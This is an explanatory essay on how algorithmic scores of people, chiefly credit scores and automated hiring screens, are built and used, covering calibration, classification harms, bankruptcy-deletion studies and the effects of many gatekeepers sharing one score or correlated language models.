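# How algorithmic scoring of people changes their behaviour and life chances

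## What is a score of a person, and how is it made and used?

A score of a person is a number that a rule computes from data about them. It ranks them against other people or estimates how likely they are to do something, such as repay a loan, crash a car, do well in a job or commit another crime. Lenders, insurers, employers and public authorities use scores to decide whom to accept, whom to refuse and how much to charge. The best known is the FICO score, which ranks American borrowers by the risk that they will fall seriously behind on a debt and usually runs from 300 (worst) to 850 (best). FICO (2026), which produces the score, puts the national average at 714 and says 90% of the top US lenders use it. In the company's survey of about 2,000 American adults, 84% called keeping or raising their score a priority for the coming year.

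### How a credit score is made

To build a credit score, a modeller starts with old loans whose outcome the lender already knows. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual procedure. The modeller takes a large sample of people's credit records at one date, looks at the same people's records 18 to 24 months later, and labels each account "good" or "bad". Modellers commonly choose to count an account as bad once it is 90 days overdue, and drop accounts that are 30 or 60 days overdue because they fit neither label. From the earlier records the modeller then builds characteristics, such as the number of missed payments, and keeps the eight to fifteen that together best predict which accounts went bad. The modeller uses a statistical method called logistic regression to assign points to each value of each characteristic, and a person's score is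 the sum of their points. Before anyone uses the scorecard, the modeller tests it on part of the sample that was not used to build it.

Here is a toy version with three characteristics. All the figures are invented.

| Characteristic | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | none: 80 points | one: 40 | two or more: 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 50%: 60 points | 50–90%: 40 | over 90%: 0 |
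| Age of oldest account | over 8 years: 40 points | 2–8 years: 20 | under 2 years: 0 |

An applicant who missed one payment, uses 70% of her credit limit and opened her oldest account five years ago gets 40 + 40 + 20 = 100 points. To turn the total into a probability, suppose the modeller has scaled the card so that 100 points mean odds of 9 to 1 that the borrower repays, and every further 20 points double those odds. For a total of *S* points,

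probability of default = 1 / (1 + 9 × 2^((*S* − 100)/20)).

At 100 points this gives 1/10, or 10%. At 120 points the odds are 18 to 1 and the risk is 5.3%; at 80 points they are 4.5 to 1 and the risk is 18%. Adding points multiplies the odds, because logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds. One missed payment lowers the score by 40 points and so cuts the odds of repayment to a quarter, whatever else is in the file. A man with two missed payments, low card balances and a very old account also scores 100 (0 + 60 + 40), so on this scorecard he carries the same risk as the first applicant, though their histories are very different.

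Whether the lender accepts a 10% risk of default depends on how much it earns from repaid loans and loses on defaults. Suppose it earns $150 on a repaid loan and loses $1,500 on a default. A hundred borrowers with 100 points would bring in 90 × $150 = $13,500 and cost 10 × $1,500 = $15,000, so the lender would lose money. A hundred borrowers with 120 points would earn it about $6,300. It therefore sets a cut-off at 120 points, and the applicant with 100 is refused, although by the lender's own estimate she has a 90% chance of repaying.

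The lender could also charge her more. At $200 a loan, the hundred borrowers with 100 points bring in $18,000 against the same $15,000 of losses, provided that the higher charge does not cause more of them to default. Lenders call this risk-based pricing. According to Kiviat's *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019), it spread from credit cards and car loans to mortgages in the late 1980s and 1990s, and lenders went from deciding whether to lend to a person to deciding what terms to offer.

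Real scores work the same way with more inputs. According to the Federal Reserve, FICO attributes about 35% of its score's predictive power to payment history, 30% to debts, 15% to the length of the credit history, and about 10% each to new credit and the mix of credit types. A single new entry can change a score a lot. In early 2025, after a five-year pause, overdue federal student loans began to appear on credit files again. The 6.1 million people who acquired such an entry lost 69 points on average within three months, according to FICO. Lenders don't always decide by the score alone, since some loan officers look into the reasons for a middling score and make exceptions for applicants who seem reliable.

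### From gossip to language models

Lenders were sorting people long before they had statistics to do it with. In the 1870s and 1880s, American merchants sold more and more on credit to strangers and began to share lists of customers who had not paid. The first consumer credit bureaus sent out agents to ask about a person's debts, drinking and gambling. *Seeing like a market* (Fourcade and Healy, 2017) describes how rating agencies placed businesses and individuals in ordered classes and circulated the results to subscribers in numerical or pictorial code. Life insurers already set prices using population statistics, and around 1903 New York Life introduced the first numerical system in the United States for rating individual applicants. Courts and prisons also came to prediction early, and *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (Parkes and Vohra, 2019) traces forecasts of reoffending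 to work by Burgess in 1928.

Lenders began using points in the 1930s, when Spiegel, a Chicago mail-order firm, and some banks scored applicants on occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood and offered credit to anyone above a threshold. The designers chose these characteristics partly by their own sense of who had moral fibre. In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, instead used a statistical analysis of several dozen lenders' loans. He found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income and that women were better risks than men. Most histories of credit scoring start with Durand, but Poon (2007) questions how much he influenced later systems, and by Kiviat's account the industry mostly ignored him.

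Commercial credit scoring begins with Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, whose firm designed its scorecard in the late 1950s. *What lenders see*, a dissertation on that scorecard, traces it to operations research, which brought military planning methods into civilian business. Fair Isaac offered the idea to fifty lenders and one replied. Lenders changed their minds partly because computers were putting paper files into standard codes by the 1960s, and partly because of the law. Into the early 1970s some lenders still awarded points for race; one scheme gave 7 for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and 0 for being black. After Congress banned this in the mid-1970s, regulators accepted "statistically sound" scoring as even-handed, and lenders adopted it as a defence against charges of discrimination. Scores based only on credit bureau files followed in the late 1980s. In 1995 Freddie Mac, the housing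 agency that buys mortgages from lenders, adopted FICO scores and made 660 the line between prime and subprime loans. Car insurers, landlords, utilities and hospitals now use credit scores too.

Where few people have a credit file, lenders have turned to phone records. For *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) spent nine months among the people in Nairobi who build credit scores from sources such as mobile-money and airtime records. About a third of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers. Default rates on digital loans in Kenya have climbed as high as 40%, partly because some borrowers swap SIM cards or pay off one loan with another.

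Employers have started to let language models rate job applicants. Unlike with a scorecard, nobody needs to collect the firm's own past hires and label them good or bad. A recruiter can give a general-purpose model a CV and ask how well the candidate would do. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on pairs of résumés, with more than 24,000 pairs of postings for each model. They found that the direction of racial and gender bias had reversed between older and newer models, so the same CV may be rated differently after a software update. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly every Fortune 500 company uses, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

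### Four things "accurate" can mean

A lender that calls its scores accurate may mean that they have any of several properties, and a score can have one without the others.

The simplest assumption behind a score is that the records are true. In the United States, creditors report to the credit bureaus voluntarily, and some report to one bureau but not another. Social Security numbers are sometimes missing or wrong, so each bureau applies its own rules for matching entries to people. As a result, two bureaus can have different files on the same person. When the Federal Reserve reviewed studies of how often the files are wrong, the studies still disagreed considerably.

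A score is calibrated if, among the people it assigns a risk *r*, a share *r* have the predicted outcome. If the toy card is calibrated, a tenth of the applicants with 100 points default. Calibration is always relative to a particular population and time. In FICO's figures, for example, the share of credit card accounts that fell 90 days behind in the year after they were scored declined in every score band from one year to the next, so a given FICO score does not stand for a fixed probability. A score can also be calibrated for a whole population but not for a subgroup. The Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants repaid better than their scores implied, apparently because their short credit files resemble those of young people, who on average repay worse.

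Ranking power is a score's ability to rank people who will default as riskier than those who will not. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen repayer. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that a rule that gives everyone the population average is calibrated by definition but ranks nobody. Conversely, if every probability on the toy card were halved, the order of applicants would stay the same, but the lender would mistake a 10% risk for 5% and lend at a loss. When the Federal Reserve called credit scoring "accurate", it meant only that people with lower scores default more often, which is a statement about ranking.

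Language models can rank people well and still give poor probability estimates. Cruz and colleagues had 17 models estimate facts about respondents to a US census survey, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. The models ranked people well, but those with extra training to follow instructions were badly overconfident when they answered in multiple-choice form. They were better calibrated when asked directly for a probability. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which covers 31 datasets and two smaller models, reports that estimates were often consistently too high or too low but still in the right order. Such errors matter little to an employer who only wants to interview the ten best-ranked applicants, but they would mislead one who takes "30% likely to succeed" literally.

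Most people expect a judgement about themselves to be right about them as individuals, which is what scores do least well. Of 100 applicants with a perfectly calibrated 10% risk, ten will default and ninety will not. Similarly, FICO reports that about 12% of credit card accounts whose holders scored 600 to 649 fall 90 days behind within a year. A lender that refuses such a person is not predicting that they will default. If it had to guess yes or no for each of the hundred applicants, it should guess "will repay" every time. It would be correct 90% of the time without telling any of them apart, so the percentage of correct guesses is a poor guide to a score's quality. Parkes and Vohra add that two algorithms with identical error rates can make their mistakes on quite different people. They also observe that human decision-makers, too, can fail to treat people as individuals. That is true,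 though a loan officer can at least hear an explanation.

### Would the harm remain if the score were right?

For any complaint about a score, it helps to ask whether the harm would remain if the score were right. The missed payment in the file of the earlier applicant with 100 points, for example, might belong to somebody with a similar name. Without it, she would have 140 points and an estimated risk of 2.7%, and she would get the loan. In that case, her refusal is an *error harm*, meaning a harm that would disappear if the data and the prediction were correct.

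Now suppose that the missed payment is hers and the 10% is calibrated. The lender refuses her or charges her $200. Her car insurer and her next landlord see the same record and also ask her for more money, and each may be right about the odds. This is a *classification harm*, which comes from sorting people and acting on the sorting, and would remain even if every score were correct. Fourcade and Healy call her position a classification situation, meaning a place in a scoring system that shapes what a person can get. They also mention companies that pay high prices for lists of people with gambling problems, where a more accurate list would do more damage. Lenders that score people on expected profit rather than risk of default can have similar incentives. Kiviat quotes a credit-scoring textbook on the ideal customer, who carries a high balance, misses the odd payment and is often "closest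 to the cliff's edge".

A classification harm is not necessarily unjust. The Federal Reserve defends pricing by risk on the ground that safer borrowers stop paying for riskier ones, and that lenders can serve people they would otherwise turn away. The term identifies only the source of the harm, and therefore the kind of remedy that could work. Better records and models can remove an error harm, but they do not reduce a classification harm and may make it worse.

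Some cases are hard to classify as either error or classification harm, and the most important is that of the ninety people who would have repaid. Suppose the lender has been lending to all hundred at $200, then adds a fourth characteristic and finds that half have a 4% risk and half a 16% risk. Both estimates are calibrated, and the ranking has improved. The first fifty can now borrow at $150. The lender refuses the other fifty even at $200, though 42 of them would have repaid. Those 42 are victims of error if a score is right only when it predicts every outcome perfectly. They are victims of classification if a right score needs only true records, calibrated probabilities and the best ranking that the data allow. A lender could meet, or be legally required to meet, only the second standard, so in practice their case is closer to classification harm, even though each of them could truthfully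 say that the lender was wrong about them.

If the extra $50 from the higher price causes a borrower to default, the record is true and the forecast was correct, but the borrower might not have defaulted without the score.

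## How much does a score change what a person can get?

The sociologists Fourcade and Healy (2013) argue in *Classification situations* that a score can do far more than push a borrower into default. In their view, scoring has become a source of class position that shapes a person's life much as owning property or having a trade does. They conclude that classification situations "may have become the engine of modern class situations".

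### Class situations and classification situations

Fourcade and Healy start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that people share a class situation when they have in common "a specific causal component of their life chances". For Weber, that component is what people bring to a market, such as property, skills or services. A landlord and a day labourer have different prospects because of what they own and can do, even if nobody has classified them.

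An organisation assigns people their classification situation. It collects records, applies a rule to them and puts each person in a tier, which determines what they can buy and at what price. In Weber's time hardly anyone but the state kept good enough records for this. Now firms do it for profit, often under rules that are trade secrets. Theories of class that look only at occupations miss this sorting, because it also happens where people borrow and buy.

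Two nurses on the same ward with the same pay and savings share a class situation, but the toy scorecard can put them on opposite sides of the lender's cut-off of 120. If one of them forgot a card payment last year, she may have 100 points and her colleague 140. The two earlier applicants with 100 points, the woman with one missed payment and the man with two, might be a shop assistant and a dentist, and the lender refuses them both. Fourcade and Healy accept that such groups often overlap with older ones, such as those of race and income, but they argue that the lender's rule creates the groups and that membership then has effects of its own.

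Risk-based pricing moved American lenders away from shutting some people out and towards lending to nearly everyone on different terms. Until Congress outlawed the practice in the late 1960s and 1970s, lenders commonly refused whole neighbourhoods, usually because of the race of the people who lived there. Scoring let them judge applicants individually. A 1978 Supreme Court ruling made it easier for them to charge riskier applicants more, because it stopped states from enforcing their interest-rate caps against national banks based elsewhere, and banks moved to the states with the loosest caps. Between 1989 and 2007 the share of households with a bank account rose from 85% to 92%, and among the poorest fifth from 56% to 75%.

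Having a bank account did not guarantee access to good credit. Since the mid-1980s, a growing share of people in almost every social group except the most privileged have reported trouble getting ordinary loans. Payday lenders, which lend small sums until the next pay cheque, required borrowers to have a bank account and typically charged annualised rates above 400%. The number of their shops grew from about 2,000 in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. The gap between what high and low scorers pay widened greatly for mortgages, car loans and consumer loans.

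The effects of a score build up over time. Somebody with a low score pays more for each loan and has less money left over, so she is more likely to miss a payment and remain a poor risk. A high score lets a person borrow at lower rates to buy a house or shares, and she gains when they rise in value. One bond strategist described the result of the Federal Reserve's attempt to bring down borrowing costs after the 2008 crisis as "monetary policy for rich people", because banks lent mostly to people with scores above 700 or so.

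This history does not isolate the effect of scores, because in the same decades interest caps fell away, middle incomes stagnated, and Americans used loans to fill gaps left by welfare programmes. Fourcade and Healy think that classification situations matter most where welfare is thin and credit plentiful; when they wrote, the United States had about 5.2 credit cards per adult and France 0.17. Payday lending is also hard to attribute to scores, because many payday lenders do not look at them. Fourcade and Healy quote a customer who approved of these lenders partly because "they're not doing credit checks". Any effect of scores there would come indirectly, from keeping people out of cheaper credit.

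### Why a low rank can feel deserved

People in a bad classification situation do not necessarily resent it. Fourcade and Healy quote a remark that the ethnographer Sudhir Venkatesh recorded from K.C., a laundromat co-owner who had given up on banks: "I wouldn't lend myself no money". In a consumer organisation's 2010 focus groups, Black users of payday loans tended to defend the lenders as businesses that took a risk on them when banks would not. White users, who had expected better from the banks, compared the loans to slavery and to selling blood.

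In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Fourcade and Healy generalise the argument beyond credit. An ordinal classification ranks people as higher or lower, whereas a nominal one sorts them into kinds, such as married or single. They argue that firms, governments and individuals now turn to rankings first, and that people come to see their rank as earned. Rank seems earned because it reflects what people did or failed to do, but not why. A credit file, for example, records a late payment but not the lost job or hospital bill behind it. Anyone can in principle climb back by behaving better, so a person who stays at the bottom appears not to have tried. Answering reviewers of the book in *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy (2025) write that algorithms produce "moral intuitions about deservingness" which hide structural inequalities. They add that people who are busy improving their own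 position find it hard to act together. People with the same credit score, unlike workers in one factory, have no way of meeting.

The focus groups are weak evidence for such a general thesis. They covered one kind of loan, and the participants' acceptance probably came as much from a long history of refusals by banks as from scoring.

Other reviewers doubted the scope of the argument. Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, argues that a wholly new kind of society ought to produce new inequalities, yet much of the book is about how algorithms reproduce the old ones of race, class and gender. Chorev also questions "eigencapital", the book's term for the standing that a person's digital record as a whole gives them, because it seems to require that everyone end up in one overall ranking. A credit card company and a university want to know different things about a person and have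 little reason to share a measure. Pardo-Guerra, in the same symposium, asks where the ordinal society exists. Mexico and Brazil have credit scores and plenty of smartphones, but no direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service that Americans use to follow their own scores, so the middle classes there may not arrange their lives around a score in the same way. Krippner points out that insurers still set most prices by categories such as age, gender and marital status, despite talk of pricing each driver by how they brake and corner.

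In their reply to the symposium, Fourcade and Healy deny that they ever predicted a single score. They say a credit score is one part of eigencapital, just as a diploma is one part of a person's cultural capital, and that many scores compete even within American credit. They do consider the habit of turning first to scores to allocate things pervasive. They answer Krippner by saying that scores and categories are two forms of the same thing. A cut-off on an IQ test turns a continuous score into the category of "gifted" children, and an insurer that attaches a price to each category has in effect scored its customers. They also say that insurers are catching up. They largely agree with Pardo-Guerra that differences between countries are a matter for research.

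The answer to Krippner is correct about the arithmetic, since the toy scorecard is only categories with points attached. The concession to Chorev weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. If no common ranking exists, a low credit score gives a person a class position, rather than just expensive loans, only to the extent that it carries over into other parts of life. Weber's definition also requires a cause of people's chances, and the evidence so far shows only correlations.

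### When a bankruptcy leaves the file

Low scorers tend to have less money, and many would have worse prospects even if nobody had scored them, so comparing them with high scorers would not isolate the effect of the score. Researchers need a case in which a person's record changes but nothing else about them does. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019) found one in American bankruptcy rules.

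Most people who go bankrupt in the United States file under Chapter 7 or Chapter 13 of the Bankruptcy Code. Under Chapter 7, they give up any assets above an exempt amount, and the court cancels most of their unsecured debts. Under Chapter 13, they keep their assets and repay part of what they owe over three to five years. Either way, a bankruptcy flag goes on their credit file. The law requires credit bureaus to delete a Chapter 7 flag after ten years, and the bureaus choose to delete a Chapter 13 flag after seven. So Chapter 7 filers keep the flag three years longer than Chapter 13 filers.

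Dobbie and colleagues took the change in the Chapter 13 filers' outcomes at the seven-year mark and subtracted the change in the Chapter 7 filers' outcomes over the same period:

effect = (*Y*₁₃ after − *Y*₁₃ before) − (*Y*₇ after − *Y*₇ before).

The method works if the groups' outcomes would have moved in parallel without the deletion, as they mostly did in the years before it. The groups need not be alike. The researchers followed about 279,000 filers in credit bureau records and 3.5 million in tax records. All had filed between 1995 and 2004 and were aged 30 to 54 seven years after filing.

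| Chapter 13 filers | Just before deletion | Effect in first year | Effect in third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 594 | +9.4 | +2.2 |
| Total credit card limits | $2,784 | +$336 | +$1,328 |
| Credit card balances | $1,819 | +$126 | +$781 |
| Share with a mortgage | 41.0% | +2.0 points | +1.3 points |
| Share with a wage-paying job | 87.5% | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |

By the third year the deletion had raised card limits by 48% and card debt by 43%, which is a lot for a nine-point rise in score. On the score that Dobbie and colleagues used, the odds of falling seriously behind double with every 33-point fall, so nine points is a modest change. Many people's scores move far more. When overdue student loans came back onto American credit files in 2025, the borrowers' scores fell by about seven times as many points on average, on a different score with a similar scale. The effects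 on their card limits and debt would not necessarily be seven times as large.

The pattern over time supports the idea of accumulating advantage. The gain in scores had mostly disappeared by the third year, but the gain in credit was still growing, presumably because people kept the cards they got while their scores were higher. Filers who started out better placed also gained more. Dobbie and colleagues divided filers into quarters by the score predicted from their age and state. Card limits rose most in the top quarter. In the bottom quarter, scores fell below those of the comparison group within two to three years, and the deletion did little to help people get a mortgage.

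More credit may not have been good for these people, since they borrowed 59 cents of every extra dollar of limit. The researchers could not see interest rates, so they could not measure the price differences that are central to Fourcade and Healy's account.

The effect on mortgages came entirely from people whose bankruptcy flags were removed between 2008 and 2011. In the boom before that, subprime lenders were willing to lend to people with a bankruptcy on file, so removing the flag made no immediate difference. How much a bad record hurts a borrower therefore depends on how cautious lenders are at the time. The later mortgage figures in the table are less reliable than the early ones, because homeowners often choose Chapter 13 to avoid foreclosure and the two groups' mortgages did not follow parallel trends for long.

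Dobbie and colleagues also tested whether the flag had helped predict who would fall behind on debt. They could still identify former bankrupts after lenders no longer could, so they compared people whose flag had just been removed with people who had the same score and had never been bankrupt. Over the next three years, the former bankrupts were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card than the others, whose rate was 19.3%. On mortgages they were 11.1 points more likely to fall behind, which made their rate nearly double that of the others.

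The deletion therefore made the scores less accurate, and the filers got more credit as a result. In the terms used earlier, the flag had caused them a classification harm. A bureau with perfect records and a better model would have kept their limits low. The lenders or their other customers also have to pay for the extra missed payments, but the study does not measure who does.

### Credit records and jobs

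Deleting the flag raised the share of filers with a wage-paying job by about 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 0.4 points. Earnings did not rise either. The results were similar in the boom and after the crash, and the effects were no larger for non-white filers, the group civil rights groups had worried about most. White men in their thirties were the only broad group with a clear gain, which was 0.8 points by the third year.

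This is partly because employers use credit records differently from lenders. Credit bureaus usually send employers a modified report with no score on it, although 52% of Americans in one national survey said that employers typically use credit scores in hiring. According to a 2010 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, only 2% of employers that check credit do so at the first screening, and 58% wait until they have made an offer. Four in five had hired somebody with a bad credit record.

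An old bankruptcy also seems to predict little about a worker. Dobbie and colleagues repeated their comparison of former bankrupts with people who had never been bankrupt, this time among people starting new jobs in the same industry at similar pay. After three years, about 35% of both groups were still in that job and about 84% were working somewhere. The former bankrupts had been about two percentage points behind on each measure in the first year. Staying employed is a crude measure of how well somebody works, but the flag would need to predict something like it to be useful to an employer.

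Dobbie and colleagues reject the possibility that employers did want these people more but that easier credit hid the effect by making people feel less need to work. More demand for workers and less supply would both push wages up, they argue, and wages did not rise. They also found no effect from state laws that restrict employers' credit checks.

The researchers acknowledge that three years may be too short to see an effect, because people rarely change jobs, and that a bankruptcy from seven years ago may matter less to an employer than a debt that went unpaid last year. In the 2010 survey, however, a third of employers said they gave most weight to the last six or seven years, and a quarter looked back further.

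Current debt seems to affect work much more than a record of past debt. Dobbie and Song (2015) found that when courts granted people Chapter 13 protection, which stops creditors from taking money out of their wages, employment rose by 6.8 percentage points and earnings by 25% over five years. This happened even though bankruptcy also put a flag on their credit reports.

### Why Sweden looks different

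Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, found nearly the opposite. They studied Swedes who had defaulted on pawnshop loans, using a policy change that shortened how long a default stayed on record. This meant that some people's defaults stayed on record longer than others' for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Each extra year of bad credit information lowered employment by 3 percentage points and wages by about $1,000, while credit fell by only a quarter as much. People whose defaults stayed on record longer were also more likely to become self-employed and less likely to move, and the harm seems to have been greatest for the more creditworthy defaulters.

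The American record mattered a great deal for credit and hardly at all for jobs, while the Swedish one did most of its damage in the labour market. Fourcade and Healy wrote in 2013 that a financial position, once established, "percolates to every aspect of people's lives". The evidence for a causal effect on credit is strong, and the effect was serious enough to determine who could get a mortgage in a crisis. For jobs, the best American evidence contradicts Fourcade and Healy's claim, at least for old bankruptcies, while the Swedish evidence supports it.

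Dobbie and colleagues attribute the difference to how rare bad records are in Sweden. In a 2008 survey, 0.6% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and 0.7% on another loan, whereas 20.8% of American households in a 2007 survey had been late on debt payments. The survey questions differed slightly, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

A bad credit record could do more damage where fewer people have one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in each of two countries, 50 out of every 1,000 job applicants would turn out to be poor workers. In the first country, only ten of the 1,000 have a bad credit record, and five of those ten are poor workers. An employer who sees a bad record faces a 50% risk of hiring a poor worker and will probably choose someone else. In the second country, the same ten people have bad records, but so do 190 others who were only ill or out of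 work for a while. About nine of those 190 would be poor workers, roughly the same share as among all applicants. A bad record there means a risk of 14 in 200, or 7%, barely above the 5% for applicants in general, so the employer can ignore it.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and the two studies differ in other ways. Most bad marks in Sweden disappear after three years, so the Swedish defaults were much more recent than the American bankruptcies. Pawnshop borrowers may also be less attached to the labour market than the American filers, 87.5% of whom were in work just before the deletion. Among the few filers without a job, Dobbie and colleagues found a small rise in the chance of finding one, but the result depended heavily on how they ran the analysis.

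If bad marks on credit files do more damage because they are rare, a rule that removes the marks of people who were merely unlucky helps those people but makes the remaining marks more damaging for people who still have them.

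## What happens when many gatekeepers use the same score?

A person refused by one lender may be accepted by another, but this is less likely if both use the same score. The same score can affect a person in many places because landlords, insurers and employers also check her credit record, or because many employers buy their screening software from one company.

### Credit records outside lending

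Rona-Tas (2017), in *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings*, calls any use of a credit rating "off-label" if it goes beyond judging whether a borrower will repay. The term comes from medicine, where it means prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. More than 90% of American car insurers use credit history. Landlords can buy reports from several hundred tenant-screening firms, some of which turn a person's record into a number resembling a FICO score. These reports can mislead even when every entry is true. If a New York court lets a tenant keep 90% of the rent in dispute, her file will show a judgment against her, because she still owes the other 10%.

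American employers took up credit checks after Congress barred most of them in 1988 from using lie detectors on applicants. In a 2009 survey of 433 firms, 60% checked the credit of at least some candidates and 13% did so for every opening. The original theory was that people in financial trouble are more likely to steal. Rona-Tas finds only weak evidence, or none, that credit history predicts job performance.

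Using a score or file beyond its original purpose also spreads mistakes. An insurer may use a different formula from a lender's, but if a credit file wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment, both formulas use the same false entry. A company with thousands of customers overcharges some and undercharges others, so its errors largely cancel out, but an error in one person's file pushes that person's results in the same direction each time the file is used.

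Employers use credit reports less uniformly, since they see them without a score. Kiviat interviewed 57 hiring professionals for a study described in *An inside view of credit checks in hiring* (2017) and reported in full in *The art of deciding with data* (2019). Some had rules, such as rejecting anyone with more than three debts in collection, but most did not, and many who did made exceptions. They generally thought a credit report revealed something about a person's moral character, but most accepted that a decent person could fall behind because of a lost job, a divorce or an illness. However, the candidate had to know to bring this up and had to sound sorry enough. Managers often judged the explanation by their own experience, so one would forgive a foreclosure that another held against the candidate. Kiviat suspects that this favours people whose backgrounds resemble the manager's.

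An applicant with a bad file may therefore fail with one employer and pass with the next. This may partly explain why deleting old bankruptcies did so little to improve Americans' chances of getting a job.

### Ten employers and one score

Shared software removes the variety in how gatekeepers judge people. As of May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies used screening algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

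Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same score and the same cut-off, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could discover the problem by checking its own decisions.

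This can happen even if the employers use different programs. Suppose they use ten, all of which handle CVs with long gaps badly. One qualified applicant in ten has such a CV, and each program rejects 90% of these applicants and about 12% of other qualified applicants. Each program still wrongly rejects about 20% of qualified applicants overall. The chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant is about 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or 3.5%, more than 300,000 times as high as if their mistakes were independent.

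These harms come from errors, but a correct score can shut people out just as thoroughly. Suppose the shared score is calibrated, ranks people as well as the data allow, and gives an applicant a 60% chance of doing the job well. All ten employers require at least 70%, so they all reject her. If each employer had made its own, rougher estimate, one or two would probably have overrated her and accepted her. A more accurate score would not help her, because she needed an employer to overrate her.

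### How often the same people lose everywhere

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Toups and colleagues, proposes looking at all the systems a person encounters instead of testing one model at a time. It uses a table with a row for each person and a column for each system, and defines a "systemic failure" as a row containing only failures. Systemic failures will be more common where the systems are worse, so *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani and colleagues, divides the observed rate by the rate that independent decisions would produce.

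Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied this comparison to real applicants. They used records covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor whose clients ask job applicants to play online games. For each position, the vendor trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees play from how random people in the vendor's database play, then uses it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. On average, the models did not recommend the applicant in 41.8% of applications, which the researchers treat as rejection because a recruiter is unlikely to look further.

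Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, the figures would be about 3% and one in 6,000. The models agree so often partly because the vendor keeps a person's game results for 330 days and feeds them to every model that assesses that person in that time. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently.

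The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Everyone passed at least 52 of them, but people apply to far fewer than 495 jobs. When the simulation limited applicants to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

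The study did not measure how good the applicants were, so it cannot show that those whom every model rejected deserved better. Ten careful employers looking for the same ability would also reject many of the same people. The results do show that the decisions are linked, which matters to applicants whether or not they deserved to be rejected.

The same applicants can be rejected everywhere even when employers use different language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. The researchers then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly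 chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced some of this agreement to the way developers train the models. They asked ten openly available models which of two candidates to call back, across 76 occupations, before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing by skills and experience, and made them agree more. The share of candidates whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, mainly because the models had become less willing to call back older people. In the one model family whose training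 the researchers could follow stage by stage, the stage that increased the age bias also brought the biggest improvement in choosing by skills.

### Does a shared score leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual complaint about shared scores confuses failing every first screening with going without a job. A person who fails them all may still get a job, and a person who passes one may not be hired. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will miss out whatever software the firms use. Even when firms share a ranking, people the first firm passes over can still be hired, because its runner-up is the next firm's first choice.

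In one worked example, two firms with one job each choose among three equally placed candidates, A, B and C. If the firms share one random ranking, C goes without a job in two of the six possible orders. If each firm uses its own random ranking, C goes without in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way. By this reasoning, the figure of one in ten million assumes that every employer will hire anyone who passes, which requires many more jobs.

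The argument holds when the number of jobs is fixed, but it applies poorly to credit. A lender can make another loan whenever it expects a profit, so a cut-off that every lender shares can increase the number of people who get no loan. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared score would exclude the same people year after year, because any decent algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent work. Whether it would depends on what goes into the score, since a credit file can show a bankruptcy for years.

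Even if the number of people left out stays the same, those people may have a complaint. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, consider a single employer with a silly rule, such as interviewing only people in purple shoelaces. They think this employer wrongs nobody unless the rule is a cover for something like racism. A rejected applicant would have to argue that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently, and it does not. But if every employer adopts the rule, she loses access to a whole area of life, and Creel and Hellman hold that a loss on that scale needs a justification. A silly rule has none, and they think that even the profit an employer makes from a rule that works may not be enough.

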